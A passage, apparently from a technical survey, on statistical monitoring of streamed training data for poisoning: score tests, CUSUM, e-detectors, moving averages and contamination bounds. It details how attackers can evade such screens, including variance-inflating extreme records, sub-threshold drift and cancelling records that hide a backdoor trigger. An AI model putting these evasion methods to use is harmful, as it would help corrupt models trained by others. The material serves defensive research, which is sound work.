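In the laboratory example, suppose the true average is 50 but the 100 reference readings happen to average 51. At the 5% level, the program accepts batches that average between 48.2 and 53.8, so it rejects more low batches than high ones. The clean batches that pass average 50.09. This bias of 0.09 is tiny for one batch, but it doesn't shrink as the stream grows. After 200 batches, it is larger than the standard error, which is 0.07. A threshold that rejects more clean batches makes the bias worse.

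For the same reason, the 5% false-alarm rate of the joint fit is an average over many possible references, but an operator has only one. If the reference readings average exactly 50, the program rejects 0.6% of clean batches. If they average 52, two standard errors too high, it rejects 22%. An operator who sees far more rejections than expected therefore has reason to suspect the reference as well as the new data.

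Cao and Wang simulated shifts close to the limit of detection. In one case, 30% of the batches were abnormal, and each of their coefficients differed from the normal value by 2/√n_t, which keeps the noncentrality the same at every batch size. With 200 records per batch, the difference was 0.14, and after 100,000 records the mean squared error of the screened intercept was about 0.0007. The error was only about 0.0001 when the same proportion of batches had very different coefficients, because the screen removed nearly all of those batches.

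If the program had accepted every batch with the small shift, the estimate would have moved by about 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042. The reported errors correspond to roughly two thirds of that, so most of the shift got through. Cao and Wang chose these shifts to represent mild differences between batches. An attacker would choose small shifts because the program usually rejects a batch with a large one.

### The flagged quarter in the crash data

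Luo and colleagues chose the 1% level for the crash data because the batches were large, which should give high power, and the data had already been extensively cleaned. The one quarter they flagged, the last of 2010, may well be a false alarm, since 27 independent tests of clean data have a 24% chance of producing at least one flag. The true chance is probably somewhat lower because all the tests share a reference, and an unlucky reference tends to cause several false alarms together.

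The quarter contained 675 vehicles, or 3.6% of the total. Removing it changed the seat belt coefficient from −1.15 to −1.14 and the intercept from −0.89 to −0.91, and no coefficient changed by more than 0.02. Dividing these changes by 3.6% suggests that the quarter's own seat belt coefficient differed from that of the remaining data by about 0.3, and its intercept by about 0.6. Each difference is only about one standard error for a batch of this size, and rounding makes both figures rough. There is no sign of a large change in any one coefficient. The mismatch may have been spread over many coefficients, or it may have come from the within-batch checks.

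An operator who had saved the records could repeat the test against other quarters. If the fourth quarter of 2010 differed from nearly all of them, it would be less likely that the alarm was false and caused by one unrepresentative reference quarter.

### Extreme records can hide from the test

Both tests divide the score by a variance estimated from the new batch. This is reasonable for detecting accidental problems, because some clean batches are noisier than others. But it is a serious weakness against an attacker who can add records to the batch, because those records can also increase its variance.

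With one parameter, Cao and Wang's statistic reduces to

$$\Lambda_t=\frac{\left(\sum_i\psi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\psi_i^2}$$

where ψ_i is the contribution of record i to the score. If one contribution is far larger than all the others combined, the numerator and denominator are nearly equal and the statistic is close to 1. The 5% threshold is 3.84, so the batch passes.

In the laboratory example, suppose an attacker replaces one of the batch's 100 readings with 10,050. The batch average rises from 50 to 150, but the statistic is about 1. If the running average already includes 5,000 clean readings, accepting the batch moves it from 50 to almost 52. This shift is about fifty times the largest that a single batch could cause when the operator used a known standard deviation.

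A cap on plausible values would stop such a crude attack. Cao and Wang also offer a robust version of their method that uses the Huber loss to limit the influence of any prediction error larger than 1.345 times a robust estimate of the noise level. They tested it on data in which 5% of the outcomes were shifted up or down at random by ten standard deviations. In the simplest setting, with 500 batches, it reduced the mean squared error of the intercept by 97%. But those outliers were random, and the Huber loss limits only the influence of prediction errors, so a record with extreme covariates can still have a large influence.

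The variance in Luo and colleagues' test has the same weakness. They note that quadratic inference functions limit the influence of large outliers on the estimate, so an extreme record that passes the test may do less harm in their pipeline. Taking the variance from the reference batch would fix the weakness in both tests, but clean batches with unusually noisy data would then cause more false alarms.

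### Keeping the reference clean and fixed

A large test statistic means that two batches differ, but it doesn't show which one is abnormal. If the reference is abnormal, the program will tend to reject clean batches and accept those that share the reference's fault.

Suppose an attacker has altered the reference readings so that they average 53, while every later batch is clean and has a true average of 50. With 100 readings per batch, the joint test at the 5% level rejects 59% of the clean batches. The batches it accepts are the highest and average about 50.95, so the attacker has shifted all future estimates by nearly 1 without altering any more data. Further poisoned batches that average 53 would pass more easily than clean ones.

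Cao and Wang's program takes its reference from the first batch, so the screen would favour the wrong group if that batch were abnormal. In one simulation, they placed the abnormal batches in the first 30% of the stream and found that the screen worked about as well as when those batches came at the end. The first batch was presumably clean, so this result doesn't show that an early attack is harmless.

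Luo and colleagues considered comparing each batch with the one before it. In their simulation, batches 25 and 26 of 100 were abnormal. False alarms increased once an abnormal batch became the reference, because the next clean batch differed from it. Two abnormal batches in a row may also resemble each other, so the test can miss the second. The test remained reliable for the whole stream when the first batch was kept as the reference.

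A moving reference is even riskier when someone is trying to defeat it. In the laboratory example, an attacker who controls the stream could raise the average by 0.5 in every batch. A test against the previous batch would flag each step about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for clean data. After 20 batches the average would have risen from 50 to 60. A test against the original reference would have caught the change well before then.

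Luo and colleagues advise against changing the reference often. If the first batch is small, they recommend combining several normal batches into a larger one, which increases power and reduces the bias from an unlucky reference. They acknowledge that the choice of reference is somewhat subjective and depends on the practitioner's knowledge of the data. Using the test to decide which batches are normal would be circular, and an attacker could exploit this by keeping each batch just below the threshold. The operator needs an independent reason to trust the reference, such as a manual check of the records or agreement between several sources that no single attacker controls.

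Keeping the reference records also lets the operator check them if someone later discovers a new kind of poisoning. An operator who has to delete the records can continue with the corrected score test, using the stored estimate and record count. But if the reference turns out to have been poisoned, the operator can't tell from those numbers which records were responsible.

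## Adding up evidence across many batches

A batch-by-batch screen keeps only its verdict on each batch, so it can't detect a long run of batches that each fall just short of being flagged. Luo and colleagues cite the classical monitoring rules that add up evidence, but their own screen doesn't do so. Cao and Wang acknowledge that a test may accept batch after batch despite small systematic deviations.

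### A small shift in every batch

Suppose each batch holds 1,000 readings, measured in standard deviations from a reference average, and an attacker shifts every batch's average by 0.02. The attacker can do this by raising ten readings in each batch by two standard deviations each. The standard error of a batch average is 1/√1000 = 0.032, so the shift is only 0.63 standard errors. A test at the 5% level flags about 10% of these batches, compared with 5% of clean ones.

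After 400 batches the stream contains 400,000 readings, and the standard error of their average is 0.0016, so the same shift of 0.02 is now about 12.6 standard errors. The screen hardly helps, because the accepted batches still average about 0.015.

An operator who counted only the flags would find about 39 in 400 batches instead of the expected 20. That excess is 4.3 standard errors, which is enough to raise suspicion but is much weaker evidence than the readings contained.

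Averaging the whole stream works well here because the attack began with the first batch. If 10,000 clean batches had come before the attack, the 400 shifted batches would move the overall average by only 2.5 standard errors. The operator needs a rule that finds the suspicious stretch even when its starting point is unknown.

### The CUSUM rule

The statistician E. S. Page published such a rule in 1954. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, compares two descriptions of a batch: f₀, the distribution of its average when the data are clean, and f₁, the distribution after a shift that the operator wants to detect. Each batch contributes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

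$$\ell_t=\ln\frac{f_1(\bar x_t)}{f_0(\bar x_t)}$$

This number is positive if the shifted distribution explains the batch better and negative if the clean one does. For a shift of 0.02 in batches of 1,000, it simplifies to

$$\ell_t=20\,(\bar x_t-0.01)$$

A batch that averages 0.02 adds 0.2 to the evidence, and a batch that averages 0 subtracts 0.2. The program keeps a running sum that never falls below zero:

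$$W_t=\max(W_{t-1}+\ell_t,\;0),\qquad W_0=0$$

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Because the sum restarts at zero whenever it would turn negative, a long run of clean batches can't offset the evidence of a later attack. W always equals the largest total of ℓ over any run of consecutive batches ending with the newest one, or zero if every such total is negative. The program finds this maximum while storing a single number.

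A batch that only just passes the 5% test averages 0.062 and adds about 1.04. With a threshold of 9.2, nine of these in a row set off the alarm.

Two measures of a monitoring rule's performance are the average run length, which is the expected number of clean batches before a false alarm, and the detection delay, which is the number of batches between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold increases both. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this trade-off in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 readings after it occurred, but with a threshold of 1 it would have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

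In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how short the delay can be. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, explains, he considered all rules whose average run length is at least γ and judged each by its worst expected delay, whenever the change occurs and whatever the earlier data looked like. For large γ, no rule can do better than about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

where D is the average of ℓ per batch after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows, and later work proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal for every γ.

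In the example D = 0.2. For an average run length of 10,000 batches the formula gives 9.21/0.2, or roughly 46 batches. The bound is exact only in the limit, and a closer calculation gives somewhat different figures. All three rules in this table look only for upward shifts:

| Rule | Clean batches before a false alarm | Batches needed to find the 0.02 shift |
|---|---|---|
| Single-batch test with a very strict threshold | 10,000 | about 990 |
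| CUSUM, threshold ln 10,000 = 9.2 | about 100,000 | about 45 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6.9 | about 10,000 | about 33 |

A threshold of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ, but here the true average is about ten times larger. Quality engineers call the strict single-batch test a Shewhart chart. Xie and colleagues note that it ignores past observations but is the best rule for catching a change in the batch where it occurs. An operator can therefore run both tests, using the single-batch test to keep out grossly abnormal batches and CUSUM to find small, persistent shifts.

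The same calculation applies to a regression. If λ is the noncentrality that one batch would have against an exactly known reference, then D = λ/2 and the delay is about (2 ln γ)/λ. Halving the shift in the coefficients quadruples the delay.

CUSUM also limits what an undetected attacker can do. With a threshold of 9.2, W stays below it only if the average of every stretch of k batches is less than

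$$0.01+\frac{0.46}{k}$$

Over 400 batches the limit is 0.011, compared with 0.062 for an attacker who has to pass only the upper threshold of the single-batch test. The limit follows from algebra alone, so it holds even if the attacker sees every value of W and controls every record. But such an attacker can keep the average at 0.01 indefinitely. Designing the rule for a smaller shift lowers the average an attacker can sustain but makes the rule slower to detect larger shifts. An operator can run several versions of the rule at once, but this either causes more false alarms or requires higher thresholds.

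### How precisely the operator must know the reference

These calculations assume that the clean average is exactly 0. If the operator estimates it from a first batch of 1,000 readings, the estimate has a standard error of 0.032, which is larger than the shift. As in the single-batch test, more new data can't make up for a small reference sample. The difference between the first batch and 400 later ones is only 0.63 standard errors, and it would still be 0.63 after 400,000.

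CUSUM fails differently. If the estimated reference is more than 0.01 too low, clean batches look shifted and W tends to rise. With a threshold of 6.9, a reference one standard error too low causes a false alarm after about 17 batches. If the estimate is more than 0.01 too high, W tends to fall even during the attack. With a first batch of 1,000, the chance of an error larger than 0.01 is 38% in each direction.

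| Readings in the reference | Its standard error | Strongest evidence that any amount of new data can give, in standard errors | Chance that W tends to rise on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.6 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 6.3 | below 0.1% |

A reference that is too low by only 0.002, a tenth of the shift, cuts the average run length before a false alarm from 10,000 to about 3,400. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 takes 250,000 readings, or 250 batches. The operator therefore needs a lot of trusted data before summing evidence about small shifts. The first quarter of a dataset like the crash records, with several hundred vehicles, is far too small.

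### Monitoring regression coefficients

In 1996, Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed a method that accounts for uncertainty in the reference. The operator fits a regression to m training records, then uses those fixed coefficients to predict each new outcome. The prediction errors scatter around zero until a change occurs. After that, they usually have a nonzero average, so their sum Q drifts away from zero.

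Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, describe the version in common use. After k new records, the program raises an alarm if

$$|Q(m,k)|\ge c\,\sigma\sqrt m\left(1+\frac km\right)\left(\frac{k}{m+k}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here σ measures the noise, c sets the false-alarm rate and η is a weight the operator chooses. The factor 1 + k/m allows for error in the training fit, which affects every prediction in the same direction. Unlike CUSUM with a fixed average run length, this rule limits the total probability of a false alarm, for example to 5%, however long monitoring lasts.

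The allowance for error implies a smallest detectable shift. In the simplest case, η = 0, c is about 2.24 at the 5% level. With each new record, a shift of δ adds δ to the sum, while the boundary rises by 2.24σ/√m, where m is the number of training records. If δ is smaller than that rise, the sum tends to fall further behind the boundary as data arrive. With 1,000 training records, the smallest detectable shift is 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations requires about 12,600 training records. With 100,000, the expected sum under that same shift crosses the boundary after about 55 batches of 1,000 records.

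More training data can slow the alarm when η = 0, because the boundary starts at a height proportional to √m. With a million training records, crossing it takes about 126 batches. A larger η lowers the early part of the boundary. Ghezzi and colleagues extend η beyond the usual limit of ½ to detect early changes faster, but these versions are slower when the change comes late. They therefore combine several weights and raise an alarm when any of the weighted statistics crosses its boundary, adjusting the critical value to control the overall false-alarm rate.

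Late changes cause another problem because the sum includes all the clean records from before the change. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) applies Page's idea to the prediction errors, so the result depends less on when the change occurs.

An attacker can also exploit a test that uses only prediction errors. If the coefficients change by δ, the average error changes by the average covariates multiplied by δ. An attacker who changes the seat belt coefficient can therefore adjust the intercept to keep the average error at zero. The operator can detect such changes by summing the whole score vector, which requires storing one number per coefficient.

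Other methods compare the coefficients directly. *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring* (2019) does this for linear regression, with no fixed end date for the monitoring. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) estimates separate coefficients before and after each candidate change, using sums such as X'X. A pipeline that deletes its records can use this method if it saves the sums at each candidate point. The 2025 paper leaves bounding the detection delay to future research.

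### Alarms that remain valid at any time

An operator who repeats an ordinary 5% test on the pooled data after each batch will eventually reject clean data if monitoring continues long enough, because every test adds another chance of a false alarm. A rule for continuous monitoring has to account for all the tests together.

An e-process measures evidence as if it were a gambler's capital. The capital starts at 1 and is never negative. On clean data, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the gambler decides to stop, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. In the running example, the program can multiply the capital by the likelihood ratio of each new batch, exp(ℓ).

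Testing a stream for a change at an unknown time requires many such bets. Lorden's method, which *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes, starts a new test with every observation and raises an alarm as soon as one rejects. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add up the capital from all the bets instead. With the likelihood ratio as the multiplier, the total M follows

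$$M_t=e^{\ell_t}\,(M_{t-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0$$

The "+1" is the stake for the newest bet. On clean data, the expected value of each stake stays at or below 1, so the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of batches. If the program stops when M reaches 10,000, the expected number of clean batches before a false alarm must therefore be at least 10,000. This argument works for any sample size and doesn't require independent batches, as long as the multiplier's expected value given the past is at most 1.

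The operator doesn't need to know the exact distribution of clean data either. Shin and colleagues tested the method on the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average before the change was −1 or lower. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. An operator could likewise define a range of acceptable averages for training data instead of a single value. The range can cover uncertainty about the reference or slight drift, but an attacker can shift the data within it.

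The false-alarm guarantee concerns clean data, so nothing an attacker does later can invalidate it. Shin and colleagues let an adversary watch the stream and choose when to start the attack. But their analysis of detection delay generally assumes that data after the attack starts are independent of earlier data, and an attacker who adapts to the stream violates that assumption.

Conformal martingales are e-processes that need no trusted reference. They test whether the records are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. One common method ranks each new record by how unusual it is among all those seen so far and bets against the ranks being random. Shin and colleagues show how to turn such tests into detectors with a guaranteed average run length. These detectors can detect an attack that begins partway through the stream, but not one that poisons records at a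 constant rate from the start, because those records are still exchangeable.

### Comparing two running averages

Keriven, Garreau and Poli (2018), in *NEWMA*, detect changes without storing raw data or knowing the clean distribution. Their program updates two averages of the same data, one with a fast forgetting rate Λ and one with a slower rate λ:

$$z_t=(1-\Lambda)z_{t-1}+\Lambda\,\Psi(x_t),\qquad z'_t=(1-\lambda)z'_{t-1}+\lambda\,\Psi(x_t)$$

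The function Ψ determines which quantity the program monitors, such as the values themselves or their squares. To detect general changes in distribution, Keriven and colleagues use random functions of the data as Ψ. The program raises an alarm when the two averages are too far apart.

Subtracting one average from the other compares recent data with older data. If the program updates once per batch with rates of 0.1 and 0.01, it compares roughly the last 25 batches with everything before them. The operator stores only the two averages.

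However, the slow average eventually catches up. If the 0.02 shift begins suddenly, the expected gap with these rates peaks after about 25 batches, at 2.3 times its usual random variation, and has almost disappeared after 400. That peak is too small for a rule with few false alarms. Dividing both rates by ten raises the peak to about seven times the random variation, but delays it to about 250 batches after the shift.

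An attacker can also increase the shift gradually. At the faster rates, adding 0.00007 per batch keeps the expected gap only as large as its random variation. At that pace, the average moves by 0.02 in about 290 batches and can keep moving. A conventional moving average with a fixed target would eventually detect this, but the operator would again need to know the target precisely.

### Detecting change in contaminated data

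Some theory assumes that a stream always contains a few bad records. In the Huber contamination model, each record comes from the honest distribution with probability at least 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution otherwise. The task is to detect a change in the honest average despite the bad records. Li and Yu (2021) point out in *Adversarially robust change point detection* that an adversary can use the bad records to create a false change or cancel a real one. Detection may be impossible if half or more of the data are bad.

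Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, work out the limits for a detector that operates as the data arrive. If the honest data have tails like those of a normal distribution, no method can reliably detect a jump smaller than about

$$\max\left\{\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)},\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right\}$$

where Δ is the number of records before the change and the jump is in units of the noise, up to a constant. The second term is the same limit from a short history as before. With 1% contamination the first term is about 0.02, the size of the shift in the running example. If the honest data have heavy tails and only a finite variance, the first term becomes √ε, or about 0.1.

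Above the limit, contamination slows detection only a little. For moderate jumps, the delay is still proportional to the inverse square of the jump, as it is for clean data. For very large jumps, the detector has to wait for several extreme records, because a single one may be contamination. Making the jump even larger doesn't shorten this wait.

These results don't directly provide a poisoning alarm, because the detectors are designed to ignore bad records and report changes in the honest ones. They therefore tolerate an attacker who stays within the assumed contamination rate. Shin and colleagues describe e-detectors for corrupted data with the same property, since their false-alarm guarantee holds even if an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the records. To catch poisoning, the operator must count a change in the contamination as a change to report.

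The models also cover only some attackers. Tang and colleagues assume that the records are independent, which excludes an attacker who chooses each bad record after seeing the previous ones. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) assumes that the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of records in any sufficiently long stretch and can't use knowledge of the whole dataset to hide a change.

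### Shifting a detector that keeps learning

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses an attacker who knows everything about the detector. The detector accepts a new point if it lies within distance r of the average of earlier points, then updates the average with that point. The attacker's best strategy is to place each point on the edge of the acceptance region, in the direction of the intended shift. Each accepted point moves the region, so the attacker can place the next one slightly further in that direction.

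How far this gets depends on how the detector forgets. Suppose the average starts with n clean points and the attacker then supplies i points in a row. If every point counts equally forever, the average moves by at most

$$r\ln\left(1+\frac in\right)$$

With 1,000 initial points, moving the average by 3r takes about 19,000 attack points. If the detector instead gives each new point a constant weight of 1/n, the average moves by ri/n after i attack points, so 3,000 are enough. Kloft and Laskov also considered removing the stored point nearest to each new one. The attacker still made steady progress against this rule, and in high dimensions did even better than against the constant-weight rule.

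The nearest-point rule was tested on real web traffic, with 250 training requests and one attack from each of 20 classes. The attacker never needed to overwrite more than 35% of the training points to make the detector accept the malicious request.

Honest data can stop the movement if the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the points. The attack pulls the average forward by an amount proportional to νr, while honest points pull it back in proportion to (1 − ν) times the distance already moved. These forces balance at

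$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore move the average by only about 0.053r, however long the attack lasts. This assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points. As the region moves, the detector may start to reject them, which gives the attacker a larger share of the accepted data. Kloft and Laskov propose a safeguard that restores a safe earlier state and pauses learning if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. With ν at 5% and α at 1%, the bound rises to 0.063r. The operator needs some honest data to measure the false-alarm rate, because the rejected points may include both honest and malicious ones.

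### Fixed and moving references

The same balance shows when a moving reference is dangerous. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction of the batches, the honest average stays constant, and the screen accepts any batch within r of its reference. If the reference is fixed at the honest average, the attacker can place batches no further than r away, so the accepted data can shift by at most νr. The long-run limits are:

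| Share of batches the attacker controls | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r | 0.053r |
| 20% | 0.20r | 0.25r |
| 50% | 0.50r | 1.00r |
| 100% | 1.00r | no limit |

A moving reference loses very little protection against an attacker with one small source among many. But an attacker who can alter a few records in every batch may control every batch average, as in the bottom row. Capping individual records again limits how far the attacker can move the reference, because the honest records in each batch then counteract the shift.

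A test against a fixed reference rejects too many honest batches when the honest data change over time. Suppose the average drifts by 0.001 standard deviations per batch of 1,000. After 100 batches it has moved by 0.1, and a 5% test against the original average rejects about 89% of honest batches. Testing each batch against the average of the previous ten flags only 5.3%, but it also flags only 5.3% when an attacker causes the same drift. The batch averages are identical in the two cases, so no statistical test on them can distinguish honest drift from an attack.

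Most monitoring methods for regression avoid this problem by assuming that the reference is clean and that honest data don't change. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) notes that methods descended from the 1996 work look for at most one change, of any size, and stop after the first alarm. In a stream that drifts, such a rule will eventually have enough data to report a change that is real but harmless. An operator can prevent this by setting a tolerance for small changes, but an attacker can then keep the poisoning within that tolerance.

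Between the two extremes, an operator can update the reference at intervals. *Real-time monitoring with RCA models* (2023) describes monitoring for a fixed period and then, if there was no alarm, extending or updating the training data. This makes the reference more precise, but it also adds data from any attack that stayed below the alarm threshold.

*Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2025) proposes an expanding baseline, which the program compares with a window of recent data. New records enter the baseline only after they reach a certain age, which gives the operator time to detect an attack before it becomes part of the baseline. If old records keep their full weight, the baseline also becomes harder to shift as it grows, much like the detector that never forgets. Boniece and colleagues work out the false-alarm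 rate for this procedure, but their proof that changes will be detected covers only their two procedures with a fixed baseline.

Those proofs also describe the change as a mixture, in which a fraction θ of the new data comes from a different distribution. This matches an attacker who adds some records to every batch. For a given kind of poison, θ must be large compared with 1/√m, where m is the size of the baseline. The method can detect changes in the whole distribution, including some that leave the regression coefficients unchanged, but it still needs a clean baseline. Boniece and colleagues offer a test for changes within the baseline, which could expose an attack that began partway through it but not one that affected all of it equally.

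An operator who has to follow legitimate drift in the data can test each batch against a moving reference and measure the total drift from the original one. When the total passes a set limit, someone should find out why before the model changes further. Comparing independent sources also helps, because a real change in the world will often show up in several of them.

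## Poisoning that a regression test cannot see

CUSUM and the other monitoring rules add up evidence across batches, but only the evidence in each batch's test statistic. For the regression tests, that evidence is essentially the batch's average score at the reference coefficients. An operator can therefore calculate in advance which kinds of poisoning would pass the tests.

### Changes that leave the average score at zero

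The average score is zero at the best-fitting coefficients. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2025) prove that any change in the data that moves the best-fitting coefficients makes the average score at the old coefficients nonzero, even if the model is wrong. In one of their simulations, a simplified neural network only roughly approximated a nonlinear oscillator. The chance of an alarm still rose quickly from about 0.1% towards 100% after the oscillator's physical parameters changed.

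If a change to the data does not move the best-fitting coefficients, the average score stays at zero and the batch will usually pass the test.

Such poisoning does little harm if the deployed model is the regression that the operator tests, because the streamed update does not change the estimate when the batch's scores add up to zero.

The batch can still affect later updates through J, the information matrix. Suppose 10,000 clean records have a covariate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its squares sum to about 10,000. An attacker adds ten records with covariate values of 100 or −100 and outcomes exactly on the fitted line. Their residuals are zero, so they add nothing to the score, but they add 100,000 to the sum of squares. The reported standard error of the slope falls by a factor of 3.3, and later clean records move the slope only about an eleventh as much as before, so any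 error already in the slope becomes very hard to correct. Capping the covariate values would prevent this.

The danger is greater when the operator screens with a simple regression but trains a more flexible model on the batches that pass. Suppose the reference regression predicts a 40% chance of injury for every driver. A poisoned batch has 250 records in each of four groups, with these injury rates:

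| | Younger driver | Older driver |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | 60% | 20% |
| No seat belt | 20% | 60% |

Two groups have 50 more injuries than predicted and two have 50 fewer. The errors cancel in each row and column, so the scores for the intercept, the seat belt coefficient and the age coefficient are all zero, and so is the test statistic. A neural network, or a regression with a term for the combination of age and seat belt, would learn the false pattern.

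An attacker can hide a backdoor in the same way. For every record with the trigger and an outcome that is too high, the attacker adds a record with the same covariates, no trigger and an outcome that is too low by the same amount. The two records' scores cancel if the tested regression has no coefficient for the trigger. A deployed model that can recognise the trigger may still learn the backdoor, and thousands of clean records without the trigger outweigh the compensating ones.

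A score test detects some changes that an accuracy check misses. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2020) shows that the relationship between covariates and outcome can change without changing the model's error rate. If the model is correct, the average score shifts under any sufficiently small change of this kind.

### Noisier outcomes

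In ordinary regression, outcomes can become noisier around the same mean without changing the average score. Whether a test detects this depends on which data are used to estimate the variance. Cao and Wang use the new batch, so the extra noise cancels out. Zhang and colleagues use clean training data. With the variance fixed this way, a batch test with four coefficients would flag 67% of batches at the 5% level if the standard deviation of the noise doubled.

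Expectile regression can also detect extra noise. If the noise is normally distributed, doubling its standard deviation lowers the 25% expectile by 0.44 of the original standard deviation but leaves the mean unchanged. By calculation, an intercept-only test at the 25% level would flag about 80% of such batches if each had 200 records and the operator knew the reference exactly. Testing at the 25% and 75% levels as well as the 50% level would therefore catch some poisoning that a test of the mean misses.

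Noise also hides real shifts in the coefficients. In Cao and Wang's simulation with a tenth of the batches abnormal, the screened estimates matched the oracle's when the noise was steady and normally distributed. When the noise had heavy tails and varied with the covariates, the mean squared error of one slope was about four times the oracle's with 200 records per batch. With 2,000 records per batch, the two errors were almost equal.

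### A few records in a large batch

Suppose an attacker poisons k of the n records in a batch, and each poisoned record shifts the score by s standard deviations. The average score shifts by ks/n, and the noncentrality is

$$\lambda=n\left(\frac{ks}{n}\right)^2=\frac{k^2s^2}{n}$$

If 25 of 10,000 records are poisoned and each is shifted by three standard deviations, the batch average moves by only 0.0075 standard deviations. The noncentrality is 0.56, and a one-parameter test at the 5% level flags the batch 12% of the time if the reference is known exactly. If the reference is a sample of 10,000 records, the test flags the batch 8% of the time.

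The effect of batch size depends on whether the attacker has a fixed number of records or a fixed share of them:

| Records in the batch | Power with 25 poisoned records | Power with 0.25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 100% |

Larger batches dilute a fixed number of poisoned records. They help against a fixed share, but only if the reference is large too.

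If the operator knows where the records came from, testing smaller batches can help. Suppose the 10,000 records come from ten sources of equal size and all 25 poisoned ones come from the same source. Testing each source separately at the 0.5% level keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5% and flags the poisoned source 33% of the time. But if the attacker spreads the poisoned records evenly over the ten sources, the chance of any flag falls to about 6%, roughly half that of a single test on the whole batch.

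Low power matters little for the tested regression, because 25 records barely change its coefficients. But a backdoor can work without changing the average. If the trigger never appears in clean data, a simple count would show 25 occurrences where the operator expected none, though the operator would have to know what to count.

An operator who doesn't know the trigger can count every feature on a long list. If the list has 100,000 words or codes, each appearing independently about once per clean batch, the operator can flag any that appears ten times or more. The chance of any false alarm in a clean batch is then only about 1%, and a trigger that appears 25 times is well above the threshold.

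Real features are less regular, because a new drug, a storm or a popular product can suddenly make a word common. An operator would therefore have to investigate many harmless surges. An attacker can also use a combination of common features as the trigger. The count for each feature may then look normal, and a list of 100,000 features has about five billion pairs to check.

### Many coefficients

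Testing the deployed model's own score would remove the mismatch between a simple screen and a flexible model, but the test would also add up random variation from all of the flexible model's many parameters. The table gives the noncentrality needed for 50% power at the 5% level. The last column gives the corresponding number of poisoned records in a batch of 10,000, if each shifts the score by three standard deviations in the same direction.

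| Coefficients | Noncentrality for 50% power | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 65 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 25 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 290 |

A joint test of 1,000 coefficients has only about a 6% chance of detecting a shift that a one-coefficient test would catch half the time. If the operator suspects the attack affects only one coefficient, testing each separately is the better choice. Even after correcting for 1,000 tests, the noncentrality needed for 50% power is about 16, compared with 75 for the joint test. Separate tests perform badly when the attacker spreads the same total shift over all the coefficients. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test.

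Small batches cause a more basic problem. Let Ψ be the matrix with one row of score contributions for each of the n records. Because Cao and Wang estimate the variance from the same batch, without subtracting the average, their statistic simplifies to

$$\Lambda=\mathbf 1^\top\Psi(\Psi^\top\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^\top\mathbf 1\;\le\;n$$

where **1** is a column of n ones. The expression is the squared length of a projection of that column, so it can't exceed n. With 1,000 coefficients the 5% threshold is about 1,075. The test can never flag a batch with fewer records than that, however badly an attacker has poisoned it.

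Slightly larger batches don't solve the problem. With 1,200 records and normally distributed scores, the statistic averages 1,000 on clean data, as the chi-squared distribution predicts, but its standard deviation is about 18 instead of 45. The threshold is therefore about four standard deviations above the average, and the test flags almost nothing.

If there are fewer records than coefficients, the variance matrix has no inverse. Luo and colleagues use a generalized inverse when their accumulated variance matrix cannot be inverted. In Cao and Wang's test, a generalized inverse would make the statistic equal to n for every batch with linearly independent score contributions, whether clean or poisoned.

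It is better to estimate the variance matrix from a large set of clean data. If the matrix is still nearly singular, Zhang and colleagues describe three options: monitoring only some of the parameters, discarding the directions in which the score hardly varies, or adding a small constant to the diagonal. They use the third option in their examples so that the test can detect changes in every direction.

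The choice matters a great deal for a rare trigger. Suppose one of the 1,000 coefficients belongs to the trigger, which never occurs in the clean data, and the other score components have a variance of 1. In the trigger's direction the clean variance is zero, so the second option discards the evidence. Zhang and colleagues choose a constant that keeps the largest eigenvalue of the matrix at no more than 10,000 times the smallest, which here means about 0.0001. The 25 poisoned records then add

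$$\frac{10{,}000\times0.0075^2}{0.0001}=5{,}625$$

to the statistic, far more than the threshold of 1,075. By comparison, 25 honest records with a new but harmless feature would add about 25.

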